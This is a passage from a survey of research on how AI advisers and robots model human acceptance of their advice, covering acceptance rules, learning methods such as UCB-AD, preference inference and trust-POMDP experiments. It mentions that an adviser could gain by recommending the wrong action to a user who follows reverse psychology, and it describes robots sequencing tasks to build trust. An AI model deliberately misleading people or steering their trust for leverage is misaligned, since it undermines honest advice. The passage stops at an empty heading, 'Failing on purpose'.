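When there are only two options, doing anything other than what was recommended means doing the opposite. Guo and colleagues' reverse psychology model still differs from the others in that case because acceptance depends on trust alone, whatever the person was inclined to do. Suppose the acceptance probability is 0.3, and earlier intelligence put the chance of danger at 90%, so the person would wear protective gear 90% of the time without advice. If the robot recommends the gear, they wear it 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 93% of the time under the disuse model, but only 30% of the time under the reverse psychology model. It seems implausible that most people would walk unprotected into a building they believe is dangerous because a robot they distrust agrees with them. The assumption matters because an adviser that plans for such a person can gain by recommending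 the wrong action.

Guo and colleagues cite psychological research on reverse psychology between humans, but they do not test the rule on people. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, built the rule into the planning of a simulated drone that advised 45 people as they searched 100 houses. They tested predictions of the participants' trust ratings, but not of their choices. When there are only two options, refusing the advice always means doing the opposite, so choices cannot show whether people follow the rule without a record of what the same people do unadvised. Bhat and colleagues recommend that future studies consider other models of behaviour.

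### Acceptance that depends on what the person was about to do

In the fallback rule, the decision to accept does not depend on the action the person would otherwise have taken. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri drop this assumption. In their model, the person sees the recommendation r, draws a default action a₀ from their fallback policy, and accepts r with probability ψ(r|h,a₀), where h is the history of earlier recommendations, actions and outcomes.

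The way acceptance depends on a₀ can greatly change the value of advice. Suppose the action a person is about to take, a₀, is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 0.2, and the adviser recommends one worth 1. If the person accepts 40% of the time in both cases, advice raises the average result from 0.5 to 0.7. If they accept 80% of the time when a₀ is worth 0.8 and never when it is worth 0.2, the overall acceptance rate is still 40%, but the average result rises only to 0.58, because they accept advice only when it adds 0.2 and never when it would add 0.8.

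A table of ψ would be even larger than a table of θ(s,a), because it needs an entry for every combination of intended and recommended action in every history. De Peuter and Kaski avoid the table by calculating the chance of acceptance from how good the two actions look to the person.

At the first stage, the person picks an action by softmax choice, with a sharpness β₁. The rule can also include a prior preference for some actions, such as a habit. At the second stage, they compare the action they have picked, a₀, with the recommendation r, and switch with probability

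P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ [Q(r) − Q(a₀)])).

Q is the value of an action as the person sees it, including its later consequences, and β₂ sets how sharply the person responds to the difference in Q between the two actions. With β₂ = 1, a perceived gain of 2 from switching gives a switching probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 88%. A perceived loss of 1 gives 1/(1 + e), the 27% mentioned earlier. If the two actions look equally good, the person switches half the time.

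Suppose a doctor values three doses at 1, 3 and 4, and the adviser recommends the one valued at 3. With β₁ = 1, the doctor initially picks these doses 3.5%, 26% and 70.5% of the time. If the doctor picked the first dose, switching offers a gain of 2, and the doctor switches 88% of the time. If the doctor picked the third, switching means a loss of 1, and the doctor switches 27% of the time. If the doctor had already picked the recommended dose, the doctor keeps it. The doctor therefore gives the recommended dose 0.26 + 0.035 × 0.88 + 0.705 × 0.27 = 48% of the time, compared with 26% without advice.

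A larger perceived gain does not always make advice more effective, because the person is also more likely to pick an action that looks good to them without advice. When there are only two actions and β₁ = β₂, advice adds p(1 − p) to the probability p that the person would have picked the recommended action anyway. This increase is largest, at 25 percentage points, when p = 1/2.

In their day-trip experiment, De Peuter and Kaski set β₂ to ten times β₁, reasoning that comparing two options is easier than searching through all of them. The person then follows few recommendations that look worse than their own plan. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10, a perceived loss of 0.1 reduces the switching probability to 27%. These numbers are meaningful only relative to the reward scale, which in this experiment puts the value of a whole trip between 0 and 1.

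### Biases in the person's view of the problem

The adviser in this model computes Q from the problem as the person understands it, which may differ from the real problem. A bias is then a difference between the two problems, so the model can represent it without changing the choice rule.

In the day-trip experiment, each simulated tourist chooses among 100 attractions. About half of the tourists have an anchoring bias, a reluctance to move far from an existing plan, and will not consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their current route. Recommending such an attraction achieves nothing, however enjoyable it would be, because the tourist's version of the problem does not include it. An adviser aware of the bias could first recommend a stop in between, which would extend the route and bring the attraction within range.

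De Peuter and Kaski's other experiment concerns a manager who decides how much of three products to make. Demand is random, but the manager plans for a single figure, equal to the mean plus k standard deviations, where k is positive if the manager is optimistic and negative if pessimistic. For example, a baker might sell 100 croissants a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If k = 1, the baker plans for 120, so a recommendation to bake 100 looks to the baker like a recommendation to turn away 20 customers.

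In the simulations, managers whose adviser took these biases into account earned an average of 185.5 over 50 steps, compared with 123.7 for managers deciding alone and 187.6 for an automated system that knew the true rewards. In both experiments, advisers that estimated each person's bias also did better than advisers that assumed the same bias, or none, for everyone. However, the simulated people followed the same choice rule that the adviser used to interpret their choices, so the results do not show how well the method would work with people who choose differently. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they did not test what happens when the adviser assumes the wrong rule.

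This rule also excludes reverse psychology, because recommending an action can never make a person less likely to take it. If the parameters are fixed, terrible advice yesterday does not make a person less receptive today, a limitation that trust-based rules are designed to correct. Since only the values of the actions matter, the same recommendation should have the same effect whoever gives it.

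### Does advice move a person, and how far?

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the adviser's identity in experiments with more than 1,100 online workers. Participants in the main experiments answered 32 two-choice questions, such as which of two cities a photograph showed. They answered by moving a slider between "definitely" one and "definitely" the other, saw advice on the same scale, and could then move the slider again. All the advice was based on the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, with some random shifts. Half the participants believed it came from an AI and half believed it came from people, and both groups were told that their source was 80% accurate.

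Vodrahalli and colleagues call a person "activated" if they move the slider by at least 3.5% of its width after seeing the advice.

| Task | Activated by "human" advice | Activated by "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Art period of a painting | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| City in a photograph | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Sarcasm in an online comment | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Income level from census data | 41.8% | 47.5% |

On average, participants expected an AI to be better than a person at every task except detecting sarcasm, and the activation rates follow the same pattern.

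To measure how far people moved, the researchers used the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If someone starts at 20 on a scale of 100, sees advice of 80 and moves to 40, the weight given to the advice is 20/60, or one third. Among participants who changed their answers, the distribution of weights did not differ significantly between "human" and "AI" advice in any of the four tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore propose an *activation-integration model*, in which a person first decides whether to use the advice and then how much weight to give it.

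A statistical analysis of the four tasks supports separating the two stages. A one-standard-deviation stronger belief in the adviser's superiority raised the odds of activation by about 28% but had no detectable effect on the size of the change. One standard deviation more confidence in the first answer lowered the odds of activation by 44% and also made the change smaller.

The role of prior beliefs is less certain than the separation. When the researchers repeated the art task and described the advice as 65% or 95% accurate instead of 80%, the estimated effect of prior belief on activation was close to zero at 65% and negative at 95%. In a smaller experiment, 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion, and their activation rates were almost identical for "AI" advice (29.7%) and "human" advice (29.8%). More experienced dermatologists were less likely to be activated, but experience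 had no significant effect on how far they moved. Participants in the main experiments received no feedback on individual questions, so the study covers separate decisions and not how people respond as they learn how good the adviser is.

An activation rate differs from an acceptance probability. The person who moved from 20 to 40 was activated but still prefers their original answer, so a model that records only the final choice would count this as a refusal. Activation also includes moves away from the advice.

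The two stages, whether a person responds to advice and how far they then move toward it, matter most for quantities such as doses. Suppose two doctors each intend to give 10 units and the adviser recommends 20. The first responds to the recommendation half the time and then moves 40% of the way toward it, so gives either 10 units or 14. The second accepts the whole recommendation 20% of the time and otherwise ignores it, so gives either 10 units or 20. Both give 12 on average, but only the second ever gives 20, which matters if that dose is dangerous or if no smaller dose works.

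*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) similarly uses one parameter for the chance that an adviser's client consults a personal AI and another for the AI's influence if they do. The adviser can adjust the recommendation to compensate if the client always consults the AI, and doesn't need to if the client never does. If the client might or might not consult it, one recommendation has to serve both cases. Suppose the adviser wants a final figure of 100, and a client who consults the AI averages the adviser's figure with the AI's 60. Recommending 100 leads to 100 if the client doesn't consult the AI and 80 if they do, while recommending 140 leads to 140 or 100. A model with only the AI's average influence would not show this problem.

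### What an acceptance probability omits

The most general response rule for a single decision gives the probability of each action after each recommendation, with no separate term for acceptance. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule for a system that advises drivers on acceleration. Such a rule can represent *partial compliance*, such as when a driver speeds up by half the recommended amount.

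Their simulation has five possible accelerations, from −1 to 1 metre per second squared. Accelerating at 0.5 gives the lowest loss, 0.82, and holding a constant speed gives 0.89. In one version, drivers comply with each recommendation 45% of the time. When they refuse a recommendation of 0.5, they mostly brake at −1. When they refuse a recommendation to hold their speed, they mostly accelerate at 1, which gives a much lower loss than braking. The expected loss is therefore 1.02 for recommending 0.5 and 0.92 for recommending a constant speed. The acceptance probability can't explain why recommending a constant speed is better, because it is the same for both recommendations.

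Ma and colleagues invented these response rates to test their method, and real drivers may behave quite differently. They also show that such detail is unnecessary if at least 90% of drivers comply with each recommendation, because 0.5 is then the best advice in this task whatever the remaining drivers do. For lower compliance, the general rule requires a lot of data, since five recommendations and five actions give 20 independent probabilities for a single traffic situation.

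Even a complete table of responses does not include the reasons for them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study of warehouses run by the Chinese company Alibaba, where software recommended a box size for each order. Workers sometimes used a smaller box because the software did not account for items that fold or compress. They also sometimes used a larger one, and the researchers suspected they did this to save packing effort. Better data about the items would prevent the first kind of refusal but not the second, where the workers' goal differs from the company's. The reason for a refusal also affects how well it predicts later ones. Drivers who refuse a route because they remember a traffic jam there may accept it next month, whereas drivers who refuse it because they dislike motorways probably won't.

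An adviser can still use its predictions of refusals that it cannot explain. In the same warehouses, changing the recommendations for orders where workers were more than 50% likely to overrule the software reduced refusals by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

An acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the recommendations people refuse are wrong. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and two people accept 50 each. The first accepts only right ones, while the second accepts 30 right ones and all 20 wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 50%, so a model with a single θ would treat them as identical.

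Estimating a separate acceptance probability θ(s,a) for each state and recommendation can distinguish good refusals from bad ones if the state contains whatever makes a recommendation right or wrong. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that when merchants at a car parts retailer overrode the software, profits rose for products early in their life cycle and fell for products in decline. A modeller can add a product's age to the state and estimate separate acceptance probabilities for new and old products. But if a merchant overrides a forecast because a customer has just mentioned a large order, the software has no record of the conversation, so the refusal appears random in its data even though the merchant had a good reason for it.

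## How can an adviser learn what a particular person will accept?

A doctor who prescribes the recommended drug may have followed the advice or may have wanted that drug anyway. The prescription looks the same in both cases, so an adviser that counts every match as an acceptance will overestimate its own influence.

Suppose a doctor's acceptance probability α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the doctor would choose the recommended drug half the time without advice. If α is 0.8, the doctor gives the recommended drug with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If α is 0.2, this probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, seeing the doctor give the recommended drug once raises the adviser's probability that α is 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. Seeing the doctor give a different drug instead lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

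The mismatch has the larger effect because only a refusal can produce it. A match can also occur because the doctor would have chosen that drug anyway, and the more likely that is, the less the adviser learns from a match. If the unaided match rate were 0.9 instead of 0.5, a match would raise the probability to only 0.52. A mismatch would still lower it to 0.2, but mismatches would be rare. To estimate an α of 0.5 with a given precision, the adviser needs three times as many observations at an unaided match rate of 0.5 as at a rate of zero, and 19 times as many at 0.9.

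The adviser also has to know the unaided match rate. A doctor who gives the recommended drug 90% of the time might accept 80% of the advice, as above, or might ignore all of it and simply like that drug. The adviser can distinguish these explanations by varying the advice. If there are two drugs and α is the same for both, the match rates for the two recommendations add up to 1 + α. A doctor who gives drug A 90% of the time when the adviser recommends A, and drug B 60% of the time when it recommends B, therefore has an α of 0.5. But this method requires the adviser to sometimes recommend the worse drug. Observing the doctor's unaided choices avoids this problem and works even if α differs between the drugs.

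### Starting from full acceptance

In the response rule of Chen and colleagues, θ(s,a) is the whole chance that the person takes the recommended action, whatever the reason, so counting matches is the right way to estimate it. Their learning method, UCB-AD (for "upper confidence bound" and "adherence"), is for an adviser that knows the task's transitions, its rewards and the person's fallback policy, but not θ. It learns over many episodes, each of which is one complete run through the task:

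1. Set the estimate of θ(s,a) to 1 for every state and recommendation.
2. Work out the best advice for the current estimates.
3. Give that advice for one episode and record what the person does.
4. Set each estimate to the observed match rate plus a margin for error, with a maximum of 1, and return to step 2.

The margin shrinks slowly as observations accumulate, because it has to be wide enough that the estimates are very unlikely ever to fall below the true values. In a task with 140 states, three actions, 10,000 episodes and a permitted error probability of 5%, if a person follows a particular recommendation 40 times out of 100, the margin is so wide that the adviser still plans as if they always accept it. The estimate is about 0.55 if they follow it 400 times out of 1,000.

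Starting too high makes sense because the best advice is worth at least as much with a more compliant person, provided that recommending an action never makes the person less likely to take it. When the estimates of θ are too high, the adviser's prediction of its own results is therefore at least as high as the best result anyone could achieve:

predicted value ≥ best achievable value ≥ value actually achieved.

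If the advice does as well as the adviser predicted, all three are equal and the advice is optimal. If it does worse, the person must be accepting advice less often than the adviser estimated, and the new observations will lower those estimates.

An adviser that starts with too low an estimate of α can stay wrong forever. In Dieckow and Murena's two-step task, an adviser that assumes an α of 0.2 recommends going left at the first fork. The person would have gone left anyway, so their response reveals nothing about α, and the adviser keeps assuming 0.2 even if the true value is 0.9.

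Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the number of episodes in which UCB-AD's advice is worse than the best advice by more than ε. The table compares this limit with those for two general learning algorithms and for RFE-AD, a method from the same paper that explores first and plans afterwards. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The last column applies the formulas to a task with 20 steps and 140 states, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

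| Method | Order of the limit | Relative to UCB-AD |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-AD | H²S²A/ε² | 1 |
| General, learns a model of the task | H³S²A/ε² | 20 |
| General, learns values directly | H⁴SA/ε² | 2.9 |
| RFE-AD | H³SA/ε² | 0.14 |

UCB-AD has an advantage over the first general algorithm, which would learn the transitions separately for each step. In UCB-AD, θ stays the same throughout an episode, so the adviser can pool its observations from all 20 steps. An error in θ causes an error of at most the same size in any predicted transition probability.

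These limits don't reliably predict how fast the methods learn in practice. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on a version of the game Flappy Bird with 140 positions, in which a player steers a bird across a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. UCB-AD lost less reward while learning than RFE-AD, although UCB-AD's theoretical limit is about seven times higher. It also did better than EULER, a leading general algorithm. The players were two simple scripts, one that went for stars and one that avoided walls. They accepted 90% of recommendations, except for advice to climb two cells at once, which they accepted 70% of the time.

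The guarantee limits the number of poor episodes but not how bad each one can be. In the earlier treatment example, task-optimal advice loses more than 24 points per patient if the doctor accepts half of it, and an adviser that initially assumes full acceptance would start with that advice. This is harmless in a computer game but not in a hospital. Planning for the lowest plausible acceptance probability avoids the harm, but then the adviser may never collect the evidence it needs to raise its estimate.

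### Learning without a description of the task

Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, consider an adviser that knows neither θ nor the task's transition probabilities. Q-learning is a standard method for learning the value of each action from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate of Q(s,a) part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Ordinary Q-learning values the next state s' by its best action. The adherence-aware version uses

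θ max_a Q(s',a) + (1 − θ) Q(s', fallback action).

If the best action in the next state is worth 10, the fallback action is worth 4 and θ is 0.7, that state counts as 8.2 instead of 10. The adviser estimates θ as the share of rounds so far in which the person has taken the recommended action.

The method requires the adviser to know the person's fallback policy in advance. The policy must also be deterministic, meaning that the person always falls back on the same action in a given state. Otherwise, the adviser could not tell acceptances from refusals. Faros and colleagues point out that one can learn such a policy by watching the person for a while.

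Even this does not show whether the person accepted when the adviser recommends the fallback action, because the person takes that action either way. If θ is 0.5 and half of the recommendations match the fallback policy, counting every match as an acceptance gives an estimate of 0.75. The adviser could avoid this by counting only the rounds in which the two actions differ.

Faros and colleagues prove that the learned values converge to the correct ones if the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. Their simulations used a constant learning rate of 0.9, which the proof does not cover. In a simulated shop and a simulated machine-maintenance task, both with a θ of 0.7, their method earned more than both ordinary Q-learning and the fallback policy. When θ was below 0.5, it was only slightly better than the fallback policy. They tracked learning in the shop over 10,000 time steps, or 27 years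 if the shopkeeper orders once a day.

### Learning a person's goals and biases during one task

An architect designing a house for a new client cannot repeat the job thousands of times while an adviser learns. In what De Peuter and Kaski call zero-shot assistance, the adviser has no earlier observations of the person and must learn about them while helping. It also doesn't know what the person wants, and the person may be unable to describe it.

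Their method, AI-advised decision-making, maintains a joint belief over the person's goals and biases. In the day-trip experiment, this belief consists of 1,024 weighted guesses. Each guess fully describes a possible tourist, including which topics interest them, how much they are willing to spend and whether they have an anchoring bias. After each choice the person makes, the adviser multiplies the weight of each guess by the probability that such a tourist would have made that choice, calculated from the two-stage softmax rule described earlier.

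An adviser needs a joint belief about a person's goals and biases because either can explain a refusal. Suppose a tourist refuses to add a museum two kilometres from their route. They may be uninterested in museums, or they may like museums but be unwilling to consider anything so far away. If both kinds of tourist would refuse 90% of the time, the refusal does not help tell them apart. Recommending a museum next to the route would help. If tourists who like museums accept it 80% of the time and the others accept it 20% of the time, an adviser who was 50% sure that the tourist likes museums would be 80% sure after an acceptance.

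The adviser takes this into account by planning with a tree search. Before each recommendation, it runs hundreds of thousands of short simulations. Each one draws one guess about the tourist from the belief and simulates how a tourist matching that guess would respond to a sequence of recommendations. The simulations that reach the branch "accepted the nearby museum" come mostly from guesses in which the tourist likes museums, so the later recommendations on that branch suit museum lovers. The value of a recommendation therefore includes the value of what the adviser would learn from the response.

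This planning takes a lot of computation. An average run of the day-trip experiment took about ten hours of processor time for 30 interactions with the tourist, or roughly 20 minutes per interaction.

In the inventory experiment, the simulated managers earned the following average rewards over 50 steps:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Watch the manager for 10 steps, infer their goals and biases, then take over | 165.6 |
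| Advice, assuming that the manager has no bias | 175.5 |
| Advice, inferring the manager's bias | 185.5 |
| Automation that knows the true goals | 187.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the advice itself, which adds about 52 points, while inferring the bias adds another 10. Assuming that every manager was pessimistic gave 173.3, and assuming that every manager was optimistic gave 179.9, so even an adviser that was wrong about many managers' biases helped them considerably.

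De Peuter and Kaski found that advising a biased manager works better than taking over from one. The advising system inferred goals slightly more accurately, but they consider this difference too small to explain the result. They argue that a larger part of the explanation is that a manager usually ignores a bad recommendation, whereas an automated system acts on its mistakes. This protection depends on people being good at rejecting bad advice. The simulated managers were, but they note that some biases could lead people to accept it.

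Advice was slower to help in the day-trip experiment because each change to the plan required an interaction with the tourist. It produced significantly better trips than the automated alternatives only from the 18th interaction. A hybrid that could also edit the trip directly was ahead from the eighth, though the tourists gave up some control. The adviser identified whether a tourist had the anchoring bias with 95% accuracy after two interactions. This knowledge began to improve the trips only after 11 interactions, because the adviser recommended nearby attractions first anyway.

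The tourists accepted more of the advice over the first five interactions, as the adviser learned about them, but much less of it after the tenth. Acceptance fell because the trips were filling up and few additions could improve them, not because the adviser had become worse at judging what the tourists wanted. Randomly chosen recommendations also became less acceptable at about the same point. An adviser that took every refusal as evidence of a low α would mistake the fall for a change in the person.

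Late in the task, the adviser's belief also showed little uncertainty about the tourist's goals, even though its estimate of them was still inaccurate. With 20 topics, there are more than a million possible combinations of interests, and 1,024 guesses cannot cover them all.

### Estimating the fallback policy directly

Dieckow and Murena assume that the adviser knows the reward and needs to learn only how the person behaves. Their *belief assistant* maintains a belief over the acceptance probability and the parameters of the fallback policy. It updates this belief as in the example of the doctor's prescriptions, except that the unaided match rate is also uncertain. The person's fallback behaviour doesn't have to be aimed at any goal.

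At each step, the assistant draws several possible people from its belief and works out the best advice for each. It then recommends an action with a probability equal to the share of these people for whom that action is best. This is simpler than De Peuter and Kaski's tree search, but it can lead to less reward than other advice based on the same belief. Suppose α in the two-step task is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The belief assistant would recommend going right at the first fork about half the time, because this is the best advice only if α is 0.8. The average reward would be 0.545. Always recommending right would average 0.59, because it gains more if α is 0.8 than it loses if α is 0.2.

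Dieckow and Murena tested the belief assistant in a grid world with areas that strongly repelled the simulated user. For α up to 0.3, the assistant earned significantly more than task-optimal advice and matched an adviser that had the user's true parameters. When the user moved at random, which the assistant's model of people did not cover, the assistant did about as well as task-optimal advice.

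Greatly overestimating acceptance was the most harmful error in the simulations. UCB-AD starts with this error, since it assumes full acceptance, and relies on later episodes to correct it. If the person will do the task only once, the adviser has no later episodes in which to use what it learned, so it has much less to gain from starting with that assumption.

### Recommendations that test the person

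If an adviser wants to learn about someone, the most useful recommendation may be one they will probably refuse. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, show this for a person who finds large changes difficult to evaluate, such as a programmer reviewing a long rewrite of their code. The chance that the person accepts a proposal is

σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)]),

where σ is the function introduced earlier that turns any number into a probability. ΔV is the improvement the proposal offers, and d is its distance from the current version. The function g converts distance into difficulty, ρ is how much difficulty puts this person off, and κ is how sharply they respond.

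In one example from Zhu and colleagues, ΔV = d, g(d) = d², ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. A proposal at distance 2 has a 50% chance of acceptance, so the response is as unpredictable as it can be. But the response reveals most about ρ when the proposal is at a distance of just over 3, where the chance of acceptance is only about 17%. Responses to very small changes reveal little because such changes are easy to evaluate whatever ρ is, and responses to very large ones reveal little because almost everyone refuses them. The effect of ρ is still growing at distance 2, so the most informative proposal is farther away, where refusal is likely. Zhu and colleagues prove that the same holds under fairly general conditions.

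They also tested whether planning for such learning helps. In one task, a simulated user values one final design at 5 and another at 4, but the adviser doesn't know which is which. The adviser can make two proposals. It can propose a final design immediately, or first propose an intermediate step towards one of them, which the user values at 1 if it leads to their preferred design and −3 if it doesn't. An adviser that considered only the next proposal always proposed a final design first, and the user ended up with the preferred one 55% of the time. An adviser that planned two proposals ahead, but did not anticipate learning from the first response, did no better. Zhu and colleagues' planner, which did anticipate this, always proposed an intermediate step first, and the user ended up with the preferred design 81.5% of the time. Average value rose only from 4.53 to 4.73, because the other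 final design was almost as good.

The benefit was larger in a second task where the best proposals were hard to evaluate. The planner succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the adviser that considered only the next proposal. The planner had no advantage when proposals were easier to evaluate.

De Peuter and Kaski, Chen and colleagues, Faros and colleagues, Dieckow and Murena, and Zhu and colleagues all tested their methods only on simulated people, most of whom followed the response rule that the adviser assumed. The results don't show how well the methods would work with real people.

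### Can behaviour reveal what a person wants?

The baker described earlier sells 100 croissants a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20, but bakes 120. An optimist might do this by overestimating demand, but so might a careful baker who knows exactly how demand varies. If demand follows a normal distribution, 120 is the right number for someone who loses about five times as much from a missed sale as from an unsold croissant. Only the optimist needs advice to bake fewer. De Peuter and Kaski's adviser would tend to attribute the extra 20 to optimism in both cases, because every manager in its model plans for a single level of demand.

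Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

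Suppose a doctor never prescribes vasopressors. At least three explanations fit:

- The doctor wants to avoid vasopressors and acts rationally.
- The doctor wants to prescribe them and always does the opposite of what they want.
- The doctor doesn't care either way and follows a fixed habit.

All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observations would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Watching how the doctor responds to advice would not help either, because one can treat the advice as part of the situation.

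Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations is not enough to rule out the strange ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the goals and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so a person who pursues their goals and one who pursues the opposite of their goals are about equally simple to describe. The explanations that the person wants exactly what they do, and that they want nothing, are among the simplest. The true explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify each of the person's biases and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it. Their argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

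An adviser can still predict acceptance, because all three explanations of the doctor's behaviour give the same chance that the doctor will accept a vasopressor. The adviser needs to choose between them only if it uses the inferred goals to decide which outcomes would be good for the person. UCB-AD and the belief assistant avoid this problem because their designers specify the reward. De Peuter and Kaski's adviser has to infer the reward, so it needs further assumptions.

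Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observations alone cannot establish them. People must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. For example, the assumption that doctors want their patients to survive makes the perverse explanation very unlikely. The baker's case is less extreme and harder to settle, because nobody would find either explanation absurd.

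Restricting the possible biases also helps. If the only possibilities are that a tourist dislikes museums or dislikes detours, recommending a nearby museum can show which it is. But the adviser then needs the right list of biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning (2025)* studies how much behaviour one needs to observe to estimate what draws people's attention when they attend to only part of a situation. Calculating the probability of their behaviour requires adding up its probability over everything they might have been attending to.

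Some ambiguity remains even if the adviser knows exactly how a person turns goals into choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II (2026)* presents a theorem that behaviour under softmax choice determines the reward only up to a term of the form

Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s')],

where Φ can be any bounded function of the state and E denotes the average over possible next states s'. If one adds up this term over a whole course of events, with the usual discounting, everything cancels except the value of Φ at the start. It therefore makes no difference to which actions are best in the task the adviser observed. It can make a difference if the adviser uses the inferred reward in another task, where the same actions lead to different states.

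It is more dangerous to assume the wrong planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. In tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a dose, a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward.

The alternative is to learn how people behave from tasks in which their goals are known. Schwarzer and colleagues train a system on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so that it can infer the reward from new behaviour without an explicit model of biases. They prove that, with enough data, its inferences become as good as the behaviour allows if the new behaviour is of the same kind as the examples. For medical advice, one could ask doctors to treat simulated patients with a stated goal, such as keeping blood pressure within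 a set range, and record how their choices differ from the best ones. The adviser would then have to assume that doctors make the same mistakes with real patients, which it could not check from their prescriptions alone.

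## How does acceptance change as the person gains experience of the adviser?

A doctor may become less willing to accept advice after a bad result, and a constant acceptance probability cannot represent this change. An adviser can plan for such changes only if it has a model of how acceptance depends on past results.

The response rule could depend on the whole history of recommendations, actions and outcomes, but there are too many possible histories to plan with. If each round can end in a success, a failure or a refusal, 20 rounds have about 3.5 billion possible histories. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) replaces the history with one number, the person's trust. Trust changes with the robot's successes and failures, and it determines the chance that the person lets the robot act. Since the robot cannot observe trust, the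 problem is a POMDP, called a trust-POMDP in the paper. The robot's belief assigns a probability to each level of trust from 1 to 7.

### Trust as a hidden state

In one task, a person and a robot arm clear a table that holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object themselves. Unlike a doctor, who hears a recommendation and carries it out, the person permits or blocks the robot's own action. The planning problem still has the same form, because the robot's choice takes effect only if the person accepts it.

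The model of the person has two parts. The first describes how trust changes. If trust is now τ, the next value comes from a normal distribution with mean

a τ + c,

where a and c depend on which object the robot reached for and on whether it succeeded, failed or was blocked.

The second part turns trust into behaviour. The person's estimate of the robot's chance of success with an object is b = σ(gτ + h), where g and h depend on the object and σ is the function introduced earlier that turns any number into a probability. The person then lets the robot continue with probability

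σ(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure).

The person makes a softmax choice between letting the robot continue and stepping in, which earns 0. The table gives the rewards and the resulting chance that the person lets the robot continue, for two values of b.

| Object | Success | Failure | Allowed if b = 50% | Allowed if b = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 62% | 71% |
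| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 27% | 80% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 5% | 86% |

Someone who doubts the robot will usually still let it take a bottle, so the robot can earn trust with the bottles before it reaches for the glass. The person's response to a bottle is weak evidence of their trust, because doubtful and confident people respond almost alike, but permission to take the glass is strong evidence of high trust.

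To fit the model, the researchers showed 222 online participants videos of the robot at work. Participants chose whether to step in and rated their trust after each object. Some saw a robot that always succeeded and others saw one that often failed. Successes raised trust, especially when it was low, and failures lowered it, especially when it was high. Stepping in left trust unchanged or slightly lower.

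Adding trust to the model improved its predictions of people's choices only slightly. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the recorded choices, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 for a version in which b stays constant. This means the model with trust makes the choices about 20 times as probable. However, it has two parameters for each object (g and h), while the simpler version has one. The Akaike information criterion, a common correction for extra parameters, in effect subtracts 1 from the log-likelihood for each, which would cancel almost the whole gain. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute the poor fit of both versions to large differences between people. The choice rule may also be too rigid, since it has no parameter for how strongly differences in value affect choices. Under this rule, even a person who is certain that the robot will succeed would block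 it from taking a bottle 27% of the time.

### The table-clearing experiments

The researchers then compared two robots, both of which always succeeded. The first used the trust-POMDP, so it began with the bottles and left the glass until last. The second ignored changes in trust and took the most valuable objects first: the glass, then the can, then the bottles. Neither robot had access to the participants' trust ratings.

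In the online experiment, 101 people worked with the first robot and 100 with the second. The trust-POMDP robot's partners stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than the other robot's partners. In the laboratory, with ten people for each robot, its partners never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The team's total reward was significantly higher with the trust-POMDP in both experiments.

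Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that early successes have a larger effect on trust, so the second robot gained more trust from each glass or can that people let it move at the start. The trust-POMDP robot did better because it reached for the glass when trust was already high.

The experiments show that the order matters, but not how much the robot gained from inferring each person's trust, because they did not include a robot that took the bottles first by a fixed rule. Inference would matter more if people's responses called for different plans, as happens when the robot is unreliable.

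### Failing on purpose

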